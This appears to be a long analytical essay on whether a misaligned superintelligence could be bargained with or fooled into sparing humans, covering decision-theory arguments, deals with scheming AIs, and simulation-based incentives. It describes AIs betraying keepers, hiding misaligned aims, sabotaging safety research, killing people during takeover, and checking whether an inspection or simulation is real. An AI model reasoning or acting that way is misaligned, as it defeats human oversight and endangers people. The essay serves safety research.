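The figure of 0.1% is less certain. A commenter compared the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. If every AI that people might create would refuse a tiny share, trying another wouldn't help. People might have to offer much more, especially with a rival laboratory close behind. They would still be relying on their ability to check the code, and an elaborate bargain could distract them from the fact that they can't.

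### Would aliens punish the betrayal?

LDT doesn't always tell an agent to exploit those who can't check on it. In the earlier example, an agent did better by cooperating even with rocks with "cooperate" written on them, because most of its other opponents punished anyone who exploited the rocks. Perhaps the universe is full of aliens like these opponents, who would refuse to trade with an AI that had betrayed its creators.

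Soares argues that the AI should weight its opponents by how much they can offer it. Keepers who release it on a guess are rocks, and they hand it the whole universe when it had promised them half. Betraying them would be a mistake only if aliens responded by withholding trade worth more than that half. He doubts that all the aliens the AI might meet could offer so much, or that many would punish it on principle. If plenty of other species also release their AIs carelessly, the AI has more rocks to exploit.

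One commenter pointed out that how much aliens could offer depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible competes with everyone for matter. But an AI might care mainly that a certain shape not exist, and aliens could give up almost nothing and still satisfy it by avoiding that shape in the regions they control. The AI might value that far more than half of our universe. Nobody knows which kind of goal a misaligned AI is more likely to have, so Soares's conclusion is safest for the paperclip maximiser he describes.

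### The price of one star

Many people would be content with much less than half the universe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts Soares's argument about large shares but thinks it fails to show that a misaligned AI wouldn't spend a tiny share of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living humans want. He complains that Soares set out to refute this modest hope, devoted much of the argument to half the universe instead, and almost conceded the point when he came back to it.

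The earlier inequality shows why the size of the share matters. If the AI has to pay a share s, honesty is worth h × (1 − s) and betrayal is still worth b. Honesty is better when

(h − b) / h > s

To earn half the universe, the keepers must be less than half as likely to release a traitor as an honest AI. To earn a star system, their decision need only depend on the AI's honesty to one part in 10²⁴, because Soares estimates that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. It is hard to believe that human judgement is less sensitive to honesty than that.

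Soares nevertheless thinks that the AI could become confident enough to refuse. Humans who compared the code of an aligned AI with that of a misaligned one would probably approve the aligned one more often. But this AI's code is fixed, and it only needs to determine whether the keepers' decision to release it depended on what it, in particular, would later do. Odds of 10²⁴ to one are about the odds against 80 coin tosses all landing heads. A superintelligence with a star's worth of computing power could examine brain scans and records of the inspection, and see that the keepers never looked at the part of its mind that would have revealed what it would do.

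The keepers might have looked in the right place by luck. Soares replies that a successful inspection would leave traces. The AI can therefore keep its promise only when the inspection actually revealed what it would do, like the salesman who is honest only with mechanics. It loses nothing by this policy when the inspectors are competent, because they would see that it keeps its promises to people like them.

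An AI could still have some doubt about its own reasoning. A commenter suggested that how widely an agent sees logical dependence might be a free choice in its design, much like its goals. One AI might recognise dependence only between near-perfect copies, while another saw some dependence everywhere. But such doubts would help us only if they favoured rewarding humans over the many other things the AI could do. The commenter thought they probably wouldn't, and compared their effect to shuffling a deck of cards already in random order.

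Soares's answer also depends on the AI wanting every star. Suppose it mainly wanted to protect a reward signal and already had more than enough resources. It would then lose almost nothing by giving away a star system, and even a remote chance of benefiting from generosity might be enough reason to do so. Soares agrees that this makes a small gift more likely, though he still expects no gift, and he calls his claim about 10⁻²⁴ a guess. Greenblatt's objection therefore seems strongest for AIs whose goals are nearly satisfied. An AI might also have reasons to be generous that don't involve its keepers, such as a chance to sell recorded human minds to nearby aliens.

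Greenblatt's hope is also modest because an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on humans might still kill hundreds of millions of them while fighting for control or racing against other AIs.

### Dai and Yudkowsky on an old argument

Wei Dai agreed that humans can't count on such a bargain, but he thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief that they could. About fifteen years earlier, the two had argued about whether smart agents would defect against less smart ones whenever nobody was watching. Yudkowsky had said the smarter agents would cooperate, because the less smart ones would otherwise predict the defection and respond to it. Dai said that this argument, applied to AI, seems to imply that if we can't solve alignment, we should "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, which should then "cooperate" by treating us well.

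Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called LDT agents friendly. He said he had meant that they coordinate well with each other, but not so well with humans. He had used "dumb" to describe a player that couldn't calculate which rounds of the game would be private but could otherwise simulate the smart players faithfully, which no human can do. He apologised for the misunderstanding. Dai then quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky had told him that he was running a small, simple simulation of a smart player in his own head, so the earlier discussion had covered at least one human.

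That old comment supports both of them. Yudkowsky clearly applied his argument to a human being. But he also warned that people would suffer if the smart agents worked out that those people were simulating them incorrectly, since the people's actions would then not depend on the agents' decisions. Soares used the same condition in 2022. I think Dai's other recollection, that Yudkowsky used to be too optimistic about how well humans could meet this condition, is better supported.

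Another commenter argued that releasing an AI isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because humanity can't make its choice depend on what the AI will do. Dai replied that the original dilemma was designed to rule out such dependence, since each prisoner chooses without seeing what the other does. Yudkowsky later proposed that players could still make their choices depend on each other, through simulation or logical inference. Players who can't do this are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and LDT gives them no reason to cooperate.

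### Paying AIs that can still be stopped

Ordinary incentives may work on an AI that is too weak to take over. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper if nobody responds. Humans will punish a theft only if punishing it leaves them better off than letting it go. If it does, and the AI isn't strong enough to escape the punishment, the AI does better by paying. A CDT agent would also pay, because the theft would cause the punishment.

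Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such AIs for their help. A "schemer" is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and waits for a chance to gain power. The proposal covers those with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. An early schemer must expect developers to replace it soon with a stronger model, which may have quite different goals, so it might accept a modest payment for revealing its misalignment, pointing out security flaws or no longer sabotaging safety research. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

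These deals reverse the positions in Soares's case. The AI delivers first and has to trust humans to pay later, so humanity is the hitchhiker. The AI has good reason to be suspicious because its developer controls its training data and everything it sees, as Potham (2026) points out in *Making Credible Deals With AI*. The foundation's website could be fake, and the signed contract could be a file the developer made up. Potham suggests escrow and "smart contracts", programs that pay out automatically, among other remedies. The *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes AIs that stay safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay them afterwards, if they verified that the AIs had complied and would spend the money acceptably.

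Developers also make their promises less believable by constantly testing AIs with invented scenarios. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers stop deceiving AIs about deals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into detailed rules. A company would reserve special markers for statements that it guarantees to be true, filter those markers out of users' messages, and have an officer review their use every quarter. It would also keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could compensate the models later. Yudkowsky and Soares, despite their pessimism about superintelligence, also think that researchers should never make promises to language models that they don't intend to keep.

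In at least one small trial, Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish. The experiment shows that a model may respond to an offer, but gives little reason to think the payment persuaded it. Rewards could also backfire. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme so that it had evidence to sell.

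Some writers want to give AIs a firmer legal position. The law professor Peter Salib favours letting AIs own property and make contracts. He told Transformer that an AI with no cooperative way to pursue its goals is left with only uncooperative ones. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines corporations run by AIs. The AI in charge could give even a badly misaligned AI some narrow work and, in return, let it use a small share of the corporation's resources for its own purposes.

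*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the value of a deal as roughly the product of four things: what each side gains, and how far each can believe the other. If any of these is zero, there is no deal. It favours exchanges that both sides can check at once, such as evidence of past sabotage in return for a payment that humans can't take back. An AI's promise never to seize power is much harder to check, and so worth much less. Developers might have little time to make such deals, because a sudden jump in capabilities could replace a model that is easy to control with one that no affordable payment would satisfy.

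## Future humans who reward simulated AIs for sparing people

The keepers of Soares's confined AI couldn't predict what it would do once it was free. Another proposal relies on people who might be able to make such predictions, the distant descendants of a humanity that succeeded in aligning its AI. They would simulate misaligned AIs and reward those that left humans alive, so an AI that had just taken over the Earth would have to consider whether it was in one of their simulations.

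### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi worked out the plan in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose humanity aligns its AI, spreads across much of the universe, and spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool a young AI, one that can already take over its world but hasn't yet made itself vastly more intelligent. If computers couldn't produce a convincing world, humanity's descendants could set aside real planets, hide them behind a fake night sky, let life evolve there, and watch it with tiny robots.

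In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building a rival, do the humans no other harm, and rewrite its code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it makes itself much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it breaks the rules, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it left some humans alive and free.

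An AI that takes over the real Earth doesn't know that its world is real. If it follows the rules, it gives up one planet and can still turn everything else into paperclips. Let p be the weight it gives to being in one of these simulations. Following the rules gains it ten planets with weight p and costs it one planet with weight 1 − p, so a paperclip maximiser that values every planet equally should accept when

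10p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The size of the universe drops out, because the AI gets the rest of it either way. If sparing humans costs c planets and the reward is R, the threshold is c / (c + R). With a reward of 1,000 planets, it falls to about 0.1%. (How an AI should arrive at p is a problem of its own.)

The idea goes back to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed a public promise on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined a rogue AI that was about to turn the Earth into computers to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. If people built a friendly AI instead, Nelson would ask it to simulate the rogue AI. He would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish its calculation if it reformed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general approach "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

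Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, pointed out that a rogue AI might not believe Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask. Turchin addressed the essay to the AI itself and wanted it to spend a millionth of its resources acting as a benevolent AI would. Matolcsi also hopes that a future AI will read his post and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers.

### AIs that hardly need the planet

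Some AIs might want only to survive, protect a reward signal or complete one enormous but finite task. Such an AI would lose little by giving up one planet, so Matolcsi would ask it for much more. He would ask it to build a successor aligned with humanity, except for a built-in duty to protect the old AI, and to hand power to that successor. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared the humans would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25% chance.

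Suppose that handing over power on the real Earth would raise the AI's risk of destruction by one percentage point. Compared with merely sparing humans, handing over power adds 0.5 × p to the AI's chance of survival and subtracts 0.01 × (1 − p), so the AI should do it if p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If sparing humans meant giving up one planet and raised the risk by only one in a million, the 25-point gain in survival would justify it at any p above about four in a million.

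Matolcsi acknowledges a weakness in the larger request, which is that the AI give everything to humans. The AI could instead keep the universe, simulate its early self many times and let every copy survive. Others could also make it similar offers, so agreeing to the request would probably be a mistake. Leaving people alive would still take very few of its resources.

### Why the payment must come from worlds that humans won

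In 2022 Soares had refuted a similar-sounding plan, in which the AI hands over half the universe and humans use part of their half to simulate it and reward the copies that hand over half. If the AI keeps everything, it gets one universe of paperclips and nobody runs the simulations. If it hands over half and humans give back 1% of the universe, it gets 0.51 universes of paperclips. Running more copies doesn't help, because humans can't return more than the AI gave them.

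Matolcsi's reward comes from worlds that humans won, where the AI would otherwise have nothing. Given one such world and one that the AI won, an AI whose policy is to accept keeps all but one planet in the world it won and gets ten in the other, nine more in total than if it refused. So Soares's comparison of 1 with 0.51 doesn't apply. Despite the title of his post, Matolcsi says there is no trick, since people in luckier worlds are giving up planets to save people in unluckier ones.

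This does require some humans to win. Suppose they win in a share w of the relevant worlds, and each winning civilisation runs N simulations and pays R planets in each. Sparing the Earth is then worthwhile for the AI when

w × N × R > 1 − w

If humans win only 1% of the time, the winners must give away more than 99 planets in total. The main dispute about pooling between civilisations is over which worlds count as relevant and how rarely humans win in them.

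### Simulation or acausal trade

Only the product of N and R matters to this AI. Ten simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth as much to it as one prediction with a reward of a hundred. For an AI that adds up planets across worlds, a simulation is just one way for humans to find out what it would do. Matolcsi therefore regards his plan as basically the same as an acausal trade in which winning humans give up planets and winning AIs give up the Earth.

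Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that in that case the simulations are unnecessary. Matolcsi agreed that they wouldn't matter to an ideal updateless agent, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. A CDT agent has no reason to trade with humans it can't affect. But if it might be in a simulation, its behaviour might cause the simulators to give it planets, so CDT recommends accepting the trade. Neal used the same reasoning to argue that a CDT agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent for an LDT agent that values planets equally, but the simulations also give agents that don't accept LDT a reason to trade.

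The simulation version also makes one objection easier to answer. Soares argued that winning humans wouldn't know whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Simulators can examine the AI they created to learn what it wants. In the trade version, Matolcsi thinks winners could sample the kinds of misaligned AI that humans tend to build and reward each with what it values, but he is less sure this argument works.

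Soares had also argued that winners would spread their rewards over countless AIs that never existed. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet for a panel of judges to settle. Winners could avoid the problem by, for example, waiting until an alien species in their region was about to launch a misaligned AI, and testing that AI.

### Committing while still ignorant

An updateless AI would keep the deal without rewriting its code. Other AIs would break it once they were confident they were on the real Earth. They would grow more confident as they spread, since nobody would have much reason to simulate so many stars, so Matolcsi requires them to bind themselves early.

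To do this, a young AI has to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself and its successors. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed, and he expects a sensible AI to solve it anyway before building anything smarter. He is less hopeful about the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, because losing part of a ten-planet reward is trivial compared with losing the universe.

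On the blog where he posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson listed ways his plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before thinking about simulations, or its programmers might have given it an axiom that its world is real. Its goal might also refer only to things outside any simulation. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but not so unlikely that trying it was worthless.

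### Could the AI recognise reality?

Soares was confident in 2022 that an AI would know when it had reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build, and an AI could check this by looking for solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of certain large numbers. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, adds other signs. Reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and its laws are simple, unlike those of a video game with an AI added. If the AI made a superhuman trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, and these would be very hard to fake.

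Such tests work well against developers who try to confuse an AI by moving it through a series of larger and larger simulations. Matolcsi agrees that nobody could fool the AI with today's technology. But his simulators have the resources of whole galaxies. They could simulate the billion traders, use real planets, or tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. The AI also can't know how much computing power exists outside its world. It can rule out a simulation run by its developers much more easily than one run by a civilisation millions of years ahead of them.

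However, the simulators' moral scruples could help an AI work out that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi insists that they create only beings who will eventually be glad to exist. A permanently miserable AI could therefore conclude that people like him hadn't simulated it, and that it was free to kill everyone. He accepts this risk rather than create such a being, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely to arise.

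### Rival simulators

In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also simulate its earlier self, in crude worlds that take little compute and where sparing humans earns nothing. With far more resources than the few surviving human civilizations, it could make its simulations outnumber theirs. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with the rewards, and that the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humans do. Some humans would give many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one.

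Simulations that offer no reward don't change such an AI's decision, because they reduce the probabilities of a human simulation and of the real Earth by the same proportion. Suppose it gives 90% of its weight to simulations with no reward, 1% to human ones and 9% to reality. Sparing people gains it 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 planets on average and loses it 0.09, so it should still spare them. The simulations with no reward would sway only an AI that ignored small probabilities or considered only the most likely explanation.

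Bushnaq himself doubted that an arms race of simulations would matter. His more serious point was that humans can get only a share of resources in proportion to their chance of winning, which might keep them alive for a year instead of a billion years. Greenblatt replied that about a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to prevent it from killing people.

Other simulators might want something else. Soares asked why they wouldn't reward an AI for making molecular corkscrews, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an alien who is upset if the AI *doesn't* kill the humans. But Matolcsi expects the AI to consider who would bother to simulate the Earth at this particular moment, and to think first of the Earth's own descendants. Descendants who care about humans would have at least as much reason to run such simulations as misaligned AIs would.

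An offer to reward an AI for making corkscrews doesn't cancel an offer to reward it for sparing people, because the AI can make corkscrews elsewhere and leave the Earth alone. Only simulators who reward AIs for killing people, or for using the Earth itself, would count against the offer to spare people. There is no obvious reason to expect many such simulators, but nobody can reliably estimate what unknown simulators want.

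### Who would pay, and would they keep their word?

Earth may be worth much more to an AI than other planets because the AI's first factories would be there. Keeping it habitable could delay the AI's expansion, and every year the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's figures, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if aliens are also claiming territory. A reward of one part in ten million would be at least ten times that loss, so the threshold would again be 1/11 or lower. If today's eight billion people shared the universe equally, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which matches the higher estimate of the loss.

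Habryka thinks this underestimates how much an AI would lose by sparing people. During an extra year, the humans might build a second AI that threatened the first, and the Earth might be a much better base for expansion than the alternatives.

A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible wherever it occurs, should reject the deal, because ten planets could hold more happy lives than one. Matolcsi would accept it anyway, since he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. His proposal needs only a small minority of future people to feel the same. Soares suspected that the winners would prefer to keep everything, because the value of a civilisation might grow faster than its size. Habryka added that the trade can only spread the benefits of winning, so it doesn't make aligning AI any less important.

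The people making the payment would have long been safe by the time it was due. Matolcsi feared that he might no longer care after a million years, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. Wei Dai objected that nothing people do today can bind them that far ahead, just as an adult wouldn't spend his fortune on comic books and action figures because he had sworn to as a child. Matolcsi thought the adult probably would keep such a promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai answered that such fractions seem trivial to us because extra money soon stops making much difference, whereas future utilitarians may value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

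The winners would be in the same position as the agent in the counterfactual mugging who has already seen the coin land heads. An updateless humanity would still give the reward, but Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. He said that if his future self followed it, he would do so because it seemed right at the time, not because of an old promise.

The AI doesn't need to be certain that it will be rewarded. One commenter suggested that it might put the chance at 50%. If only half of the winning civilisations went through with the plan, each would have to give twice as much to offer the AI the same expected reward. If almost none did, even the largest reward they could spare might be too small.

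### Karma tests and later work

The plan fails if aligning AI is so hard that no civilisation ever manages it, since there would then be no successful civilisation to reward AIs for sparing people. A superintelligence might be able to prove that alignment is this hard. Matolcsi suggested that simulators could tamper with an AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances, which would give every AI a reason to distrust a low estimate. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, from April 2025, extends this idea to mathematics.

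In a "karma test", simulators edit their subjects' minds so that false mathematics seems proven and all the evidence agrees with it. In one imagined world, the rulers are old ladies who practise magic and believe that mathematics requires magic to exist. The simulators watch how these rulers treat the weak and reward only the kind ones, giving them far more resources in the real world. A superintelligence that knew of such tests couldn't rule out being in one, even after proving that humans always lose. The hope is that it would therefore spend a billionth of the universe on being kind to weaker beings.

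One commenter objected that a few humans running strange tests to influence a superintelligence would be poor evidence that such tests are common. Matolcsi thought that an AI that couldn't trust logic would have trouble working out what its testers wanted, since they might care about rocks or about agents that don't exist yet. The proposal's answer is that the universe has room for kindness to all weaker agents, but this doesn't settle what counts as an agent. The proposal also relies on an enormous reward to make up for a tiny probability, and the AI would find an equally enormous reward for cruelty just as hard to rule out.

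Matolcsi would start by trading with more familiar partners, such as worlds that diverged from ours on the day ChatGPT came out, and only gradually extend the trade to stranger ones. He said in the same discussion that he would now write many things in his 2024 post differently but mostly stood by it.

Redwood Research's later work mentions these ideas only in passing. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) excludes the possibility of a simulation from its estimates, calling it "a huge complication". *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) treats a similar mechanism as a danger. Fitness-seeking AIs want things such as reward or continued deployment, and many could be satisfied with few resources. People or other AIs trying to seize power could therefore win them over easily, perhaps with "remote incentives" that don't require access to the AI project. The AIs that future humans could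 persuade to spare people with the smallest rewards may also be the easiest for someone else to recruit to help disempower people.

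## Two AIs told that one of them is simulated

Matolcsi's offer works only on an AI that gives enough weight to being in a simulation. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he and Soares argued about how an AI should set that weight. Their argument reduced to a short puzzle that well-informed people answered in opposite ways.

Soares had claimed that the survivors of luckier worlds wouldn't know which AIs to reward and would end up offering "all sorts of junk". Matolcsi made up the puzzle to show that this didn't matter. It involves two AIs in a single universe, not a multiverse. One is in the real world, and the other is in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy. They have different code, histories and goals (one wants paperclips, the other corkscrews), and their worlds look different. Neither can tell whether its world is real.

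God tells both AIs that they are the only two in the universe and that one of them is simulated. If the simulated AI gives up one of its planets, it gets ten planets in the real world. If the real AI gives one up, it loses the planet and nothing else happens.

Matolcsi expected both AIs to give up a planet. The aliens would then have saved a planet in the real world just by simulating some AI that couldn't tell it was simulated. They wouldn't have needed to copy the real AI or find out what it wanted.

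Soares thought this was wrong. He hid his own answer behind a spoiler tag and invited readers to post theirs, trusting them not to look at his first. He hoped good answers would weaken his belief that most people outside his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find strange questions about decision theory very hard to answer correctly.

### The part on which decision theories agree

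The main decision theories all give the same rule here, although Soares called this a decision theory question. The stakes are the same as in Matolcsi's offer, so an AI should give up a planet if p, the probability it assigns to being the simulated one, is above 1/11, or about 9%. CDT gives this rule because, as in that offer, a simulated AI's choice causes the reward. EDT gives it because the AI's choice is no evidence about which of the two it is. LDT gives it even if the agent suspects that the other AI's choice depends on the same computation as its own, because the other AI would turn its ten planets into corkscrews, which are worthless to a paperclip maximiser.

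The disagreement is about p, a self-locating probability, which is the probability an agent assigns to being in one place rather than another. An agent can be unsure where it is even when it knows everything the world contains. Someone who wakes up in one of two identical hotel rooms may know the hotel's whole floor plan and still not know which room she is in. Likewise, each AI in the puzzle knows that one of them is real and the other simulated, but not which one it is.

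Soares thought the AIs should reject the obvious value for p, ½, which would make giving up a planet worth 10 × ½ − ½ = 4.5 planets on average.

### Guessing which AIs physics produces

In Soares's view, the trick lies in what God says. By telling the AIs that they are the only two, God implies that they are about equally real. An AI in our situation has no such assurance and has to judge from what it sees. Suppose it sees a world that obeys quantum physics and accepts the many-worlds view, on which reality keeps splitting into branches. Soares's reasoning then goes like this:

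1. The AI may have arisen directly from physics, on a branch with a substantial share of reality. Call the probability of this r.
2. It may instead be in a simulation that a civilisation on some branch is running. But the simulators don't know exactly which AIs physics produces, so they have to choose from a longer list of plausible ones.
3. If that list is 2^N times too long, the chance that they choose this particular AI is smaller by a factor of 2^−N. The probability that it is simulated is then about r × 2^−N for each simulation they run.
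4. Unless the number of simulations is comparable to 2^N, the AI should be almost certain that it is real. The simulators can't afford that many, because they would owe ten planets for each one.

N counts the simulators' extra uncertainty in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no question they can't answer. Suppose there are four of these questions, such as whether the AI wants paperclips or corkscrews and whether its creators have two eyes or four. That leaves sixteen equally plausible AIs. Physics produces one of them, and the simulators choose one at random to simulate. On Soares's reasoning, the real AI gives a weight of 1 to being real and 1/16 to being simulated, so p is 1/17, or about 6%, and the AI keeps its planet.

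With only three open questions, p would be 1/9 and the AI would still give up the planet, so the argument works only if N is more than three. Soares expected N to be far larger. He guessed that simulators would still have at least 50 bits of uncertainty after spending a star's worth of resources on the problem, and he thought 1,000 bits was quite plausible. At 50 bits, they would have to run more than a hundred trillion simulations to change the AI's decision.

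Soares explained why even such a rich civilisation would be so uncertain with the example of a gas that somebody compressed into the corner of a box a long time ago and then released. The gas now fills the box, and it is easy to write down a plausible arrangement of its particles. But if we ran the laws of physics backwards from that arrangement, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner, whereas the particles of the actual gas would.

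Suppose the box holds only ten particles and the corner is an eighth of the box. Running a plausible arrangement backwards puts each particle in the corner with probability about 1/8, so only about one arrangement in 8^10, or one in a billion, has the right history. N is then 30, and it is far larger for a real box of gas, which has vastly more particles. Starting from a guess about the gas ten minutes ago hardly helps, because it was only slightly more compressed then.

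Soares thought civilisations were like this gas. Simulators could easily invent a believable Earth, but to simulate only the Earths that physics really produces, they would basically have to start from the big bang.

### An AI that is equally ignorant

Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty as its simulators. In the example with sixteen plausible AIs, the real one doesn't know that physics produced its kind rather than one of the other fifteen. From its perspective, the real AI and the simulated AI each had a 1/16 chance of turning out like this one. The factor of 2^−N applies to both possibilities and cancels, which brings p back to ½.

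He gave a simpler calculation of the same point. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed in aligning their AI, and that each of these runs two simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 fail, so there are 50 real takeovers. The other 50 run 100 simulated ones. A misaligned AI that knows only these figures should put the probability that it is simulated at 100/150, or 2/3. On the puzzle's terms, the AI would then gain about 6.3 planets on average by giving one up.

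A real AI would know much more than this. It might know that its planet's gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its creators have two eyes and that the man who built it is called Sam Altman. Each of these facts is surprising, but Matolcsi argued that they are equally surprising whether or not the AI is simulated. If the name had a one in a thousand chance of turning up in either case, the odds would remain two to one in favour of a simulation.

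The odds would change if the AI knew more about physics than its simulators did. If it had somehow worked out that every real AI of its type has a creator called Sam Altman, while the simulators picked the name from a list of a thousand, the odds in favour of a simulation would fall from 2:1 to 2:1,000. Soares's argument therefore works only if the AI knows, or is entitled to assume, that it is the kind of AI that physics produces, while Matolcsi's works only if it has no such advantage. Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI would understand what physics produces better than superintelligent simulators do, and that seems right for an AI that has only just taken over its world.

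### Two other answers

Oliver Habryka posted an answer close to Soares's, though he wrote it after reading the hidden text. He thought an AI with sensible starting probabilities should be able to tell whether it was the kind that would exist in reality or only in a simulation. Matolcsi called this clearly false, since the simulators could, as a last resort, rerun evolution on a real planet. Soares also thought it was mistaken, because the simulators would discard any AI that could work out it was simulated, but he approved of Habryka's remark that there are too many possible AIs for anyone to simulate them all. Habryka then said he had answered the puzzle without thinking hard about its context.

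Joachim Bartosik asked how the AIs could come to believe the message. If God speaks to an AI, then its universe contains a powerful being, and the AI may simply obey. If the AI reads about the offer in its training data, it will probably dismiss it as nonsense. A message from the edge of the region the AI could observe might be more credible, since the sender would be too far away to interfere. But such a message would be a remarkable coincidence, and sending it would take much more than ten planets, so the AI would suspect a simulation.

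Bartosik's answer leaves open what p should be if the AIs believe what God says, which is a premise of the puzzle. But his doubt matters for Matolcsi's plan, which relies partly on a future AI reading Matolcsi's post and taking it seriously.

Two answers are too few to show whether people outside the institute are bad at such questions, and one of them came from someone who had already seen the solution.

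### How long it takes to describe where you are

The commenter dxu defended Soares using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that favours simple explanations. Its explanations are computer programs that reproduce everything the reasoner has observed, and each extra bit in a program halves that program's weight.

One program that explains the AI's observations would compute the physics of all the quantum branches and then specify where the AI is. Another would compute the same physics, find a branch with a spacefaring civilisation, locate one of its simulations, and then specify where the AI is inside it. Because the second program has extra steps, dxu expected it to be longer and to have less weight. Adding up the programs for every possible simulation wouldn't make up the difference. The simulators live much later, when there are exponentially more branches to search,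 and few of those branches would contain a simulation that matched the AI's observations exactly.

Matolcsi thought the two descriptions were equally long. To find an AI on the real Earth, a program must specify the branch, the planet, and the AI's time and place on it. To find a simulated AI, it must specify the branch, the planet that houses the computer, and the AI's time and place on the simulated Earth. If using a computer made a difference, the simulators could let life evolve on a distant real planet instead, and the description would then have the same form as the one for our Earth.

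Soares accepted this for simulators with only one possible simulation to run. But if they have 2^N to choose from, the program must also specify which one they chose, which takes N more bits. Each bit halves the weight, so the weight is again multiplied by 2^−N.

### Assuming that the world has a simple explanation

Soares also answered Matolcsi's claim that the AI is as ignorant as its simulators. He argued that any sensible AI assumes its observations have a simple explanation. It sees evidence of an orderly past that began with the big bang, but it can't check this by computing the whole history of the universe. It could in principle be a "Boltzmann mind", formed by random motion complete with false memories, but that hypothesis explains nothing because it has to list every detail of what the AI observes. "Physics, starting from the big bang" is a far shorter hypothesis, so the AI concludes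 that it is either real or in a simulation that imitates reality very closely.

An imaginary AI, one that neither physics nor any simulator ever produces, would reason in the same way and reach a false conclusion. Soares replied that these AIs don't exist, so the assumption never misleads anyone. He was uneasy about this and called it a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack". As far as he knows, nobody has a proper theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason about such things. This is hard because the AI favours an explanation that would be simple if a certain calculation gave the right result, and that calculation is impossibly long.

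The assumption seems reasonable, but it isn't enough for Soares's argument. The AI can use it to rule out being a Boltzmann mind, but not to rule out being simulated, because a simulation that somebody actually runs is also part of an orderly world. The simulators' computer has a history that goes back to the big bang, just as the real Earth does.

### The bet and how it ended

Matolcsi thought most of this was beside the point and was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet. The two would agree on one or three judges, show them either the discussion or a four-paragraph summary, and let them decide who was right. Soares accepted, betting that a majority of three judges would agree with his hidden answer.

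No judge considered the question, because Matolcsi changed Soares's mind while the two were privately working out the terms of their bet. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares said that his argument about the simulators' uncertainty was "straightforwardly incorrect" and that his earlier guess had been wrong. Matolcsi thanked him and recommended such bets to anyone stuck in an endless debate, saying that writing statements for a panel of judges had made them both express themselves more clearly.

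On probability, Soares conceded that the simulators' uncertainty exists only in their minds. They may not know which of the 2^N candidates to run, but once they run one, that simulation is an ordinary physical event on their branch. A program that follows the physics will reach it without needing N extra bits to make up for what the simulators didn't know.

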